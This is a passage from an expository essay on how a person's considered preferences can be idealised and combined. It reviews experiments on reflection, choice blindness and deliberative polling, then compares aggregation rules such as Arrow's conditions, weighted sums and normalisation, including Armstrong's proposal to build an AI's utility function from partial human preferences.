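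This pair of choices breaks a rule called the independence axiom, which requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common. Suppose each gamble is decided by a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option she takes. Her decision matters only if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, and in both choices those tickets offer either $1 million on all eleven or $5 million on ten and nothing on the other. According to the axiom, she should therefore choose the same way both times. Someone who disagrees can reply that losing a certain million through one unlucky ticket would be much worse than losing a gamble she would probably have lost anyway.

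In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people imaginary choices of this kind, showed them arguments for choosing the other way, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. In a second experiment, people read and rated arguments on both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the axiom more compelling, but in the Allais problem most of them chose as the axiom requires. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call this result puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

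The first experiment was very small, and participants could not win anything. However, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that newer experiments, which meet current standards, have confirmed that people often keep such choices after reading the argument against them. None of these experiments can show whether these people understood the argument and rejected it or didn't fully understand it.

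### Changing the choice or the rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow. Sessions lasted about an hour, with real money at stake. For each of six rules, a participant decided whether to have a computer apply the rule for her or to choose for herself. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked gamble A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C.

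On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give the same person C instead of A, to check that people weren't accepting whatever they saw. Only about 10% accepted these opposite rules.

Participants then chose between gambles on which people often break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but wanting to follow a rule evidently did not help people follow it.

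Finally, participants who had broken a rule they accepted saw the rule and their choices side by side, and could change either, both or neither. In the 468 such conflicts, participants changed their choice of gambles to fit the rule 47% of the time, gave up the rule 13% of the time, and left the contradiction in place 37% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. They suspect that some people left contradictions in place because they were tired, since this happened more often towards the end.

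Results for the independence axiom were weaker, with participants changing their gambles to fit it in only 34% of conflicts. When Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested the axiom online with 500 people, participants changed their gambles to fit it in 31% of conflicts. Those who had accepted the opposite rule changed their gambles to fit that rule just as often. Online participants may have paid less attention, but if people adjust their choices to a foolish rule as readily as to a sensible one, their adjustments are poor evidence of what they really want.

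Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design favoured the rules. The foolish opposites may have made the ordinary rules look better, and participants saw no reason why anyone might want to break them. In their version, with 237 people in Bonn, they left out the opposites and spelled out what each gamble paid on every possible draw. One gamble gave a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. Another gave the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so it looked clearly worse. But the first gamble paid nothing on the draws where the second paid €30, so someone might choose the second to avoid the regret of missing out.

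For each rule, the Bonn participants also reconsidered all their relevant choices together, whether or not they had accepted or broken the rule. This produced 948 cases, one for each person and rule. About a quarter contained a violation that Herweg and colleagues could interpret clearly. Participants kept their choices and rejected the rule in 70% of these cases, and corrected their choices and kept the rule in the other 30%.

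Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data, examining each rule separately. They found only two of the six standard rules for which people were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. One was transitivity. The other was that removing an option a person did not choose should not change their choice. A diner who chose fish over steak and pasta would break this rule by switching to steak because the pasta had run out. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for this second rule with 451 new participants, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even after someone points it out.

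That explanation doesn't account for all the evidence, because transitivity is a simple rule and most of the clear violations of it in Bonn were intentional. The disagreement matters for anyone designing an idealisation procedure. If a friend shows Mara a simple principle that her choices violate, she may well change the choices to fit it, but she may keep them if the friend also mentions a good reason for an exception.

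### The same choice in two forms

Like Railton, whose work they cite, Benjamin and colleagues assume that what matters is what a person would want after full deliberation and without reasoning errors. Their experiment was meant to bring people a little closer to that condition. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several forms. For example, one screen showed a 50% chance of reaching a second 50% chance, and another showed this as a single 25% chance. Students who chose differently on two such screens saw both answers together. Without stating any rule, the researchers asked whether it made sense for the answers to differ, and let students change one, both or neither.

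Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and went through the procedure again. Their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second, and their circular rankings fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When they saw conflicting pairs of answers, they brought them into agreement 46% of the time, but they changed pairs that already agreed only 1.9% of the time, so they were not just changing answers because somebody had asked about them.

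Benjamin and colleagues compared each student's choices across the two sessions, because a student could have become consistent in one way at the first and in a different way at the second. Students' first answers in each session matched 68.1% of the time, and their final answers matched 72.2% of the time. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, the match rate rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Reflection therefore pushed people slightly towards the same preferences each time, but more than a fifth of their considered choices still changed within a month.

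One inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently at an imagined age of 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment or had never had that option. They did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues think some of these students may really care about what they gave up. Similarly, if Mara turned down a good job in the city to move to the town, she might want more from life there than someone born in the town would.

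Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised an answer. In 46% of replies, students said their first choice had been a mistake, and in another 38%, they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take both kinds of reply as signs that students came to understand their preferences better, but the second could also mean that the procedure created a new preference.

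The researchers admit that they may have hinted at the answer they expected, because the screen told students they had chosen one way in one question "but" another way elsewhere. They also don't know whether more rounds would have led to further changes.

### Philosophers who stop to think

In real life, people rarely have someone to point out their inconsistencies. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise or a pause for thought would protect people from inconsistency without this help in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*. They compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields on two well-known puzzles.

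The first puzzle was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person, either by diverting the trolley onto another track or by pushing a man into its path. People who consider the pushing case first are more likely to judge the two acts alike. The second was a version of Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. People tend to prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble. When the same outcome is described as 400 certain deaths, they tend to prefer the gamble.

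The order and wording of the cases influenced the philosophers as much as the other academics. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the time to think of other versions of the case and other ways to describe it, but this made no difference. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the puzzles, who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issues involved.

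In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) had already found that the order in which philosophers considered cases also affected which general principles they accepted afterwards. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This is a small, measured example of path dependence, and it raises a difficulty for reflective equilibrium. If the first case a person considers influences both her principles and her later judgements, the principles and judgements may agree only because she started with that case.

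A forced pause in a questionnaire is a very weak form of reflection, and these results don't rule out that a longer exercise would help. Each participant also saw the cases in only one order, so she couldn't notice how the order affected her answers. Other exercises have worked better. Benjamin and colleagues review four experiments in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing between gambles. This removed the effect of wording in one experiment and reduced it in the other three.

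### Reasons for answers nobody gave

Asking people for reasons can also lead them away from their original views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 volunteers a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. As a participant turned the pages, a hidden trick in the survey sheet reversed two of the statements she had rated but left her ratings unchanged. If she had agreed that governments should not monitor people's email, the sheet now showed her agreeing that they should. The researchers then asked her to explain her answers.

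Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness. These people may still have had real opinions, since some may have trusted the sheet over their memory or felt too embarrassed to say that something was wrong.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues. They asked some participants only to confirm the altered answers, and others to give arguments for them as well. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and those who had given arguments had moved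 considerably further. Embarrassment would not explain this lasting change. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. Participants with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but those more involved in politics did not.

A week is too short to show how long the new opinions would last among friends who remembered the old ones, but the experiment does give a reason to be careful when questioning Mara. Suppose a neighbour tells her, "You've always loved that boatyard," and asks her why. If she has forgotten how doubtful she was when she arrived, she may come up with good reasons and then believe them. A friend who wants to learn whether she really prefers P could influence her in the same way, just by asking her why she does.

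### A weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, a more ambitious exercise, a varied group of citizens studies and discusses policy questions, and researchers measure their opinions before and after. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe America in One Room, a poll that brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to discuss five major issues over a long weekend.

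According to Stanford News (2021), the voters rated 49 policy proposals, and Republicans and Democrats began very far apart on 26 of them. By the end, the two parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and the movement was statistically significant on 19. A comparison group of 844 voters who stayed at home changed little. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans also rose by 13 points, and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

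The new opinions may not have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site of the Hoover Institution, describes the moderation as a short-run effect and asks students why people ultimately went back to their old views. But when Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later, they still found significant differences in how the groups intended to vote (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*).

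The comparison with people who stayed at home cannot show what changed the participants' minds, because the weekend combined information, discussion and the company of people from the other party. Supporters of deliberation usually assume that people change their minds because they hear good reasons. *Change for the Better* points out that if minds change because of conformity or social power, there is no reason to think the new opinions are better than the old ones.

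In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues asked whether discussion brings people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, those they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which are much like idealised preferences. They looked for signs of group pressure, which might make a group's members more alike, push the whole group towards an extreme, or draw everyone towards the views of its wealthier, better-educated or male members. Across 21 deliberative polls, they compared opinions before and after discussion in 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, and found no strong or regular tendency of any of these kinds. Members of a group became very slightly more alike, but groups also became slightly more moderate and moved slightly away from the views of their advantaged members.

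These results are encouraging, especially compared with Asch's experiments, in which more than a third of answers followed an obviously mistaken majority. But deliberative polls have moderators and balanced materials, and their participants go home afterwards, while Mara has to live with the people she talks to. The lack of a general pattern also doesn't show that arguments changed people's views, since pressure could push different groups in different directions.

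*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers more direct evidence about arguments, from an event with 617 participants in 116 groups. A language model helped the researchers classify 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups tended to move towards the positions their members had spoken up for, and the link was stronger when speakers justified those positions well. It was no stronger when the arguments were new to the discussion.

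The results fit best with people taking up views that someone defends well, even if the defence is familiar. The quality of the justifications should have made little difference if people were only following the most vocal side, and new arguments should have mattered more if people were mainly learning things they hadn't heard before. However, the researchers did not control who said what. Speakers may find it easier to justify a view their group already leans towards, and a well-justified statement may come from someone the others want to please.

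### From gambles to a way of life

People most reliably became more consistent when someone showed them two of their own answers that conflicted. Pausing to think did not make the philosophers more consistent, and people who argued for views falsely recorded as their own came to believe them. An accurate record of what she has said may therefore help Mara more than advice to think harder. If she told her sister in March that she could never give up her convictions, and told a neighbour in June that she would be glad to, a friend could show her both remarks and ask what she makes of them.

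Making her preferences consistent would not settle which life she should choose. Suppose she prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. She can remove the contradiction by reversing any one of these preferences. Reversing the first puts Q at the top, reversing the second puts R there, and reversing the third puts P there. An experimenter who counted contradictions would record the same improvement each time. Asking whether she would reach the same ranking again a month later is more informative, and the Cornell students' final choices show that people often don't, even with simple investments.

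Gambles also differ from values because a student who switches from one gamble to another gives up nothing she has built her life around. The largest prize in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment was $30, and the Cornell investments were for a retirement more than forty years away. Mara's convictions are bound up with her friendships, promises and habits. These might make her convictions harder to change than a preference between gambles, or give her stronger motives to defend them badly. Experiments on gambles can show that people will often correct a mistake once they see it, but not whether someone's wish to belong is a mistake.

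Survey questions about politics and morality come closer to the values people live by. Worryingly, politically involved people noticed no more of the false answers than others did, and philosophers with settled opinions were as influenced by the order of the questions as anyone else. Caring about a subject, or having thought about it for years, may protect people from these effects less than they expect. But a survey rating is only a small part of holding a value. Someone tricked into defending email surveillance in a study may still refuse to read her partner's letters.

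In an experiment closer to Mara's situation, researchers could follow newcomers to close-knit towns. They could ask the newcomers on arrival what they cared about and why, then ask again a year later, first without showing them their old answers and then with those answers in front of them. Those whose answers had changed could say whether they had learned something, forgotten what they used to think, or come to want a different life.

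## Combining wants that conflict within one person

After careful reflection, Mara may still want both to conform and to live among people with different convictions. Suppose a friend scores P, Q and R by how well each would satisfy these two wants.

| Life | Conformity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| P: she adopts the town's values | 10 | 0 |
| Q: she joins in but keeps some convictions | 6 | 3 |
| R: she lives apart | 0 | 4 |

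The friend now needs a rule for turning two columns of sub-utilities into one ranking. Most available rules come from the study of elections or from work on people who are unsure which moral theory is right. These rules give different answers for Mara.

### Counting the wants on each side

The simplest rule compares two lives at a time and picks the one that more of Mara's wants favour. Conformity and diversity rank the three lives in opposite orders, so every comparison is a tie and the rule gives no answer. Any third want would break the ties, however little she cared about it. If she would quite like a garden, and R has the largest garden and P the smallest, R comes first.

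With three or more wants, the rule can also lead to a circle. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that people who judge by many criteria will have circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the informal experiment behind this claim in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A beats B on intelligence and money, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and money.

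Seventeen students chose in this circle, and none chose in the opposite direction. If they had been choosing carelessly, some should have done so, which suggests they were probably counting how many criteria favoured each candidate. The other 45 produced an ordinary ranking, 21 of them by intelligence.

A later experiment suggests that such circles are not typical. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, then compared four models that allow circles with four that don't. All four models without circles explained the choices better.

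Requiring a larger majority doesn't prevent circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that preferring an option that is better on eleven criteria out of twelve can still produce a circle of twelve options. Ignoring small differences can also produce a circle. In an example they take from Tversky, an employer hires the more intelligent candidate unless two candidates' IQs differ by less than three points, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 115, 117 and 119, and seven, three and no years of experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence.

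Someone with circular preferences might pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where she started with less money. If she compares two options at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order controls the result. For example, if she compares A with C first, she will end with B, because C beats A and then loses to B.

Some philosophers still think that circular preferences can be reasonable. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality rules them out only in some cases, and *Voting paradox with a single voter* defends them for choices between gambles with several attributes. Bar-Hillel and Margalit find that the best examples are cases where the value of an option depends on what a person rejects to get it. But Mara has to live somewhere, and if her preferences are circular, she will prefer another life to whichever one she picks.

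### Arrow's conditions inside one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting is not the only rule with such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* introduces the result with three people who rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. If we replace the people with one person's wants, Arrow's conditions become:

- The rule produces a complete ranking without circles, however the wants rank the options.
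- If every want favours one option over another, that option ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how each want orders those two.
- No single want always decides the ranking.

When there are at least three options, no rule meets all four conditions.

Some of Arrow's conditions are less compelling for combining one person's wants than for an election. A dictator is objectionable because other people lose their say, but a recovering alcoholic may be right to let the wish to stay sober override everything else they want. List's *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* extends Arrow's theorem to groups whose members each rank options along several dimensions, and finds that one dimension can dominate just as one person can.

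The philosopher Susan Hurley questioned whether a rule for combining one person's conflicting wants must work for every possible set of rankings. A voter may rank three candidates in any order, but how acts rank in kindness depends on what the acts are like, so not every order is possible.

Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly each want favours an option. Moving from P to Q lowers Mara's conformity score by 4 and raises her diversity score by 3, but a rule that uses only rankings ignores these amounts. Sen avoided Arrow's problem by allowing rules to use this kind of information.

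### A weighted sum with unknown weights

In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that does use strengths. Applied to one person, it requires both her overall preferences and each of her wants to follow the standard rules for choosing between gambles, so that a gamble is worth the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It also requires her to be indifferent between two gambles whenever they are equally good by each of her wants. Her overall utility must then be a weighted sum of her sub-utilities, one for each want. If she also prefers whatever is better by all of her wants, the weights are positive.

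Under these conditions, Mara should prefer Q to a coin toss between P and R, because Q scores 6 for conformity and 3 for diversity, while the coin toss averages 5 and 2. If she ranked Q below both P and R, she would have to prefer the coin toss, so she can't consistently rank Q last. If Q had scored only 4 and 1, she couldn't consistently have ranked it first. So whether a compromise is good depends on how much it satisfies each want.

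Let w be conformity's share of the total weight, and 1 − w be diversity's. P then scores 10w, Q scores 3 + 3w and R scores 4 − 4w. R comes first if w is below 1/7, Q if w is between 1/7 and 3/7, and P if w is above 3/7. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine w. Adding the raw scores weights the two wants equally, so P comes first with 10 points, against 9 for Q and 4 for R.

### Putting the scores on one scale

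The raw sum is correct, and P is best, if one point of conformity matters to Mara exactly as much as one point of diversity. But if the friend scored each want separately on whatever scale was convenient, conformity could just as well have run from 0 to 5. The totals would then be 5, 6 and 4, and Q would rank first.

One form of normalisation rescales each want's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. P then scores 1 + 0 = 1, Q scores 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35, and R scores 0 + 1 = 1, so Q wins.

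The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord report Andrew Sepielli's objection that the choice of scale is arbitrary, since we could instead equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Sen had made a similar objection to using the method to combine different people's preferences.

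MacAskill and colleagues add that range normalisation gives too much influence to all-or-nothing views. They imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony to saving 10 billion lives, and 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes the two scales the same length, so the lie counts for as much as the 10 billion lives of agony. Sophie must then tell the murderer the truth, even if her confidence in the strict theory is only 0.000001%. An absolute wish never to break a promise could dominate a person's other wants in the same way.

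They propose instead equalising the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, to give each theory "equal say". A theory that scored all options the same would have no say, so they measure a theory's say by how far its scores are from being all the same. On a graph with one axis for each option, this is the distance from the line where all the scores are equal, and it is proportional to the square root of the variance. They also reach this method by requiring that a tiny increase in a person's confidence in a theory should improve her decisions, as judged by that theory, by the same amount whichever theory it is.

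Q also ranks first for Mara under variance normalisation. Subtracting each want's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives totals of −0.24 for P, 0.55 for Q and −0.32 for R.

However, MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal say only for theories whose strengths cannot be compared. Mara may know that she cares more about belonging than about diversity. Giving her wants equal say would then discard the information her friend needs.

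### An option nobody should choose

In a fourth life, S, Mara adopts the town's values and helps drive out the few people who don't share them. It scores 10 for conformity and −20 for diversity. S is no better than P for either want and much worse for one, so she has no reason to choose it.

S nevertheless changes the result of range normalisation. Conformity still runs from 0 to 10, but diversity now runs from −20 to 4, so the difference between P and Q on diversity shrinks from 0.75 to 0.125. The totals become 1.83 for P, 1.56 for Q, and 1 each for R and S, so P wins. Variance normalisation also switches to P.

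Adding an option can also change the result of the Borda count, a voting method. For each want, it takes the number of options ranked below a given option, subtracts the number ranked above, and adds up the results across all the wants. P, Q and R tie at 0 when they are the only options, but when S is added, P gets 1 point, Q and R get 0, and S gets −1.

| Rule | Best of P, Q and R | Best with S on the list |
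|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | P | P |
| Sum after equalising ranges | Q | P |
| Sum after equalising variances | Q | P |
| Borda count | three-way tie | P |
| Product of raw scores | Q | Q |

MacAskill and colleagues accept that their method's verdict can change in this way. They tentatively prefer it to a method that considers every conceivable option, partly because nobody could work out the variance of so many options. They also point out that moral theories, unlike voters, cannot misreport their rankings to get a better result. But the person who lists the options can still influence the result by choosing which ones to include. If Mara already favours P, she can make the method select P just by adding S to the list.

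They do have a partial remedy, which they introduced so that splitting one option into two wouldn't change the variance. It gives each option a size, and the two halves together have the same size as the whole. Mara's friend could give S a small size because she is so unlikely to consider it. If S has 1% of the total size and the other lives share the rest equally, variance normalisation still picks Q, but if S has 2%, it picks P. How she should live then depends on the size given to an option she would never choose.

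The last row of the table is the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, who used it to study bargaining. It multiplies the scores instead of adding them, giving 0 for P, 18 for Q and 0 for R. Stretching either scale multiplies every product by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. S gets −200 and has no effect on the others.

The product depends heavily on where we set zero, though. If we measured diversity from S's score instead, P would get 10 × 20 = 200 and Q would get 6 × 23 = 138. Negative scores are also a problem, because a life that scored −10 and −20 would also get 200. In bargaining, zero is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Two people who fail to agree can walk away, but Mara has to live one life with both wants, so it's unclear what zero should be for each want.

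### Extreme scores and shifting weights

In a weighted sum, a want with a small weight can still decide the result if its scores are extreme enough. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define this problem mathematically for moral theories and propose two alternatives to the sum. One picks the option with the highest median score, and the other uses an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. If five wants score a life at 4, 5, 5, 6 and −1,000, the median is 5. That is sensible if the −1,000 comes from a whim on a badly chosen scale, but terrible if it comes from the wish not to spend one's life in agony.

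Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers a person who would refuse one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, this preference is infinitely strong and would outweigh everything else. Tomasik would treat it as extremely strong but finite, so that it still counts in the sum but doesn't decide every question.

Weights that change with the circumstances cause a different problem. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that if context can reset the weights on moral theories freely enough, some rules will rank an action above one that is better according to every theory. Something similar could happen if a friend judged each life by the weights Mara would have while living it. A life that scores 9 for conformity and −1 for diversity is worse than P on both counts. But if that life made her care only about conformity, its overall score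 would be 9, and if P made her care only about diversity, P's would be 0, so the friend would rank the worse life above P.

### Building one utility function from many small preferences

The friend assumes in the table that Mara has two clear, separate wants. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, starts instead with the many small and contradictory preferences that a person expresses or would express if asked. He aims to combine them into one utility function that an AI could use when acting for that person.

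The raw material is what Armstrong calls partial preferences. Each contrasts two situations in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and leaves everything else the same. The AI would find them with short hypothetical questions, because long questioning can create preferences that weren't there before. It would then:

1. group similar preferences and extend each group to all situations, so that a fear of one dark alley becomes a general dislike of violence and theft;
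2. put the groups on a common scale and weight them by how strongly the person holds them;
3. use her meta-preferences to raise or lower those weights;
4. add up the results.

Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, might do charity work and play aggressive online games. Preferences about what kind of person to be seem more fragile, so Armstrong suggests combining them with a formula that gives the most influence to whichever is least satisfied.

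Armstrong is very reluctant to discard a preference completely. Keeping a weak one usually makes little practical difference, but an AI with an oversimplified goal could be catastrophic, and nobody knows exactly when simplifying a goal stops being useful.

Armstrong illustrates this with someone who has thought little about population ethics, the study of how to value worlds with different numbers of people. She vaguely favours maximising total happiness, likes equality, prefers simple theories, and remembers many good and bad societies from history and fiction. One argument in the field starts by adding people whose lives are worth living and ends by favouring an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The AI predicts that she would accept its reasoning but hate its conclusion.

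The AI combines her conflicting wants instead of making her choose between them. It gives total happiness some extra weight because she finds the argument persuasive, keeps her concern for equality, and adds a third component that fits the examples she remembers. The resulting function favours worlds that do well by all three standards. It mainly rules out worlds that score as high as possible on one standard but very badly on the others.

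Critics discussing this example doubted that keeping every preference is so safe. If one of a thousand weak preferences had a mistake in its definition that let it reach a score of a million, the AI might pursue that one and ignore the rest. Armstrong agreed that simply adding up the preferences is risky, but still thought throwing preferences away was a bad idea.

Another criticism is that the common scale depends on how much the person can do. Armstrong compares what would happen if she did everything she could to satisfy a preference with what would happen if she did everything she could to thwart it, and treats this gap as equally large for every preference. If Mara became mayor and could do great harm to diversity, the everyday difference between P and Q on diversity would therefore count for less, although she cared about diversity as much as before. Armstrong claims only that the method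 is better than the known alternatives.

### Whether averaging makes a person less coherent

Phil Goetz argues that averaging whole value systems is worse than choosing one of them. Goetz was criticising a proposal to average the values of different people, but the argument also applies to one person whose values vary with her mood or the people she is with.

Goetz represents a value system as a network. Each value has a strength from 0 to 1, and each pair of values has a connection from −1, if they always support opposite actions, to 1, if they always support the same ones. To measure internal conflict, Goetz multiplies each pair's two strengths by their connection, adds up the results and reverses the sign, so a lower number means less conflict.

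Suppose that, of three values, A agrees with B and B agrees with C, but A opposes C. A person with strengths of 1, 1 and 0 has a conflict score of −1, as does a person with strengths of 0, 1 and 1. Their average has strengths of ½, 1 and ½ and a score of −0.75, which means more conflict than either person has. The average is also unstable, because raising A to full strength would lower the score to −1.

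Goetz also shows that averaging people's values gives the same expected conflict as a patchwork that takes each value from a randomly chosen person. If evolution and reflection have made real value systems more coherent than such patchworks, then picking any one person's system should on average give less conflict than averaging them all.

The calculation is correct, but critics asked why anyone should want to minimise conflict. A shopper who likes large loaves and low prices has conflicting values, because large loaves cost more. The shopper should look for a good loaf for the money rather than learn to like small ones. One critic pointed out that a machine that cared only about paperclips would be very consistent. Another suggested that political camps are often coherent because of bias. Someone who sees the strength of both sides in the abortion debate has more internal conflict than a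 partisan, and may understand the question better.

Goetz replied that conflict is a drawback that people needn't always eliminate, and that the model fits moral rules better than shopping. Somebody who tries to be both a soldier and a Christian who turns the other cheek, for example, can't just look for the best mixture of the two. Even so, the measure gives Mara a reason to drop one of her wants but doesn't help her choose which. If both have full strength and always oppose each other, her conflict score is 1, and dropping either would bring it to 0.

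### Voting neurons and hidden motives

Tomasik describes conflict at the level of neurons, comparing a decision to an election in the brain. Some groups of neurons vote for sleep and others for staying up to answer a comment. If staying up wins by 55% to 45%, the person only weakly prefers it. The strength of a preference also depends on how many neurons vote, so the urge to pull a hand out of scalding water is strong both because the vote is one-sided and because so many neurons take part.

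The process that turns a mind's conflicting wants into action can be distorted. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind in which the signal from the emotional centre is reversed on its way to the part that controls action, so that the mind seeks out whatever makes it suffer. Someone who judged its wants only by its behaviour would help it to suffer. Tomasik would instead go by the signal before it was reversed, and end the suffering.

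The danger is neural authoritarianism, Tomasik's term for overruling a person on behalf of their neurons. Suppose most of your neurons would accept a kick in the knee for a day at an amusement park, but you refuse. Tomasik feels sorry for the overruled neurons but would not let anyone kick you. An outsider's reading of your brain could easily be less accurate than your own judgement, and the power to overrule people for their own good attracts corrupt leaders. If you agree to the kick but your neurons would dislike it more than they would enjoy the rides, Tomasik is more inclined to stop you. Nobody can yet count such votes for a choice like Mara's, and with three lives to choose from, the neurons' majority preferences could form a circle like May's.

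In Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, a mind has two parts with very unequal power. The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power. It can reward or punish the conscious part and change what that part values as an end in itself. The conscious part does all the acting and talking, and doesn't know the unconscious part exists. In this model, a mathematician may honestly love number theory, then suddenly decide it is a waste of time and take up philanthropy, because philanthropy now promises more status. The model also explains how someone can sincerely seek power to help others, then lose interest in helping them after getting it.

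Wei Dai asks whose preferences we should count if we want to help such a person. If we count those of the whole agent, the unconscious aims are the real ones and number theory is only a means to them. If we count only those of the conscious part, we respect the part we usually identify with, but the answer depends on the day we ask. We could compromise between the two, but Wei Dai couldn't see what would justify it.

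One reader replied that dependence on chance is no objection, since people fall in love partly by chance and still want their partners for their own sake. The same reader doubted the model's psychology, because too few people gain status from mathematics to explain how many devote themselves to it. Another reader would count the conscious part's preferences, including any sympathy it has for the unconscious part after learning about it.

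If Mara accepted this model, she might suspect that her wish to share the town's values comes from a desire for status. But her love of diversity could have the same origin, if it once won her the respect of her friends in the city. The suspicion weakens both wants and gives her no reason to favour either.

### Whether meta-preferences should win

Mara may wish that she cared less about conforming. Her friend could treat this meta-preference as a veto on conformity or as a reason to give it less weight. With the raw scores, a veto leaves only the diversity column, so R wins. Halving the conformity scores instead gives P 5, Q 6 and R 4, so Q wins, as it does for any cut of more than a quarter but less than five sixths.

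Examples such as Parfit's addict support giving meta-preferences a veto. Tomasik thinks most of the trouble with wanting what we don't enjoy would disappear if meta-preferences could override other wants, or at least compete strongly with them.

But a meta-preference can be worse than the preference it opposes. A man whose parents taught him to be ashamed of crying may wish that he never wanted comfort, and granting that wish would not help him. Armstrong therefore keeps a strong love for a particular person even when it conflicts with a vague wish to live up to some formal standard, and would give less weight to meta-preferences that a person holds confidently but in ignorance.

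Meta-preferences can also apply to themselves. A wish for simple values is itself simple, so it would strengthen itself, while a wish for complex values is also simple and would undermine itself. Armstrong avoids such loops by arranging meta-preferences in levels, with each level affecting only those below it. This ordering doesn't justify giving higher levels more authority, but a rule that adjusts weights at least lets a strong want outweigh a weak wish to be rid of it.

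### Conflicts with no correct answer

There may be no right value of w for Mara to find. Armstrong is convinced that people have no true set of values underneath their contradictory ones. He argues that we can infer different values from the same person's behaviour and thoughts depending on our assumptions, and that a person's meta-preferences conflict too much to settle which values are right. A critic replied that philosophers may yet make progress on the question, as mathematicians and scientists did on questions about method that once seemed just as confusing.

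A person can be unable to decide between two options without finding them equally good. If P and Q were equal for Mara, a slightly nicer house in P should make her prefer P. If she is still as torn after hearing about the house, her scores for the two lives were probably never equal, and a more precise calculation won't help.

She can still rule out some options. Her friend could look at how she has weighed belonging against independence before, for example when she left a choir that expected its members to share a faith. If those choices suggest that w is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, Q ranks first at the lower end and P at the upper end. But R is worse than both throughout that range, and S is worse than P whatever the weights are.

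To choose between P and Q, she may have to give her reasons their weights while deciding, as Nozick described. She could also try Q first, because it would be easier to switch from Q to P than the reverse.

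## Deciding whether a wish to conform counts towards welfare

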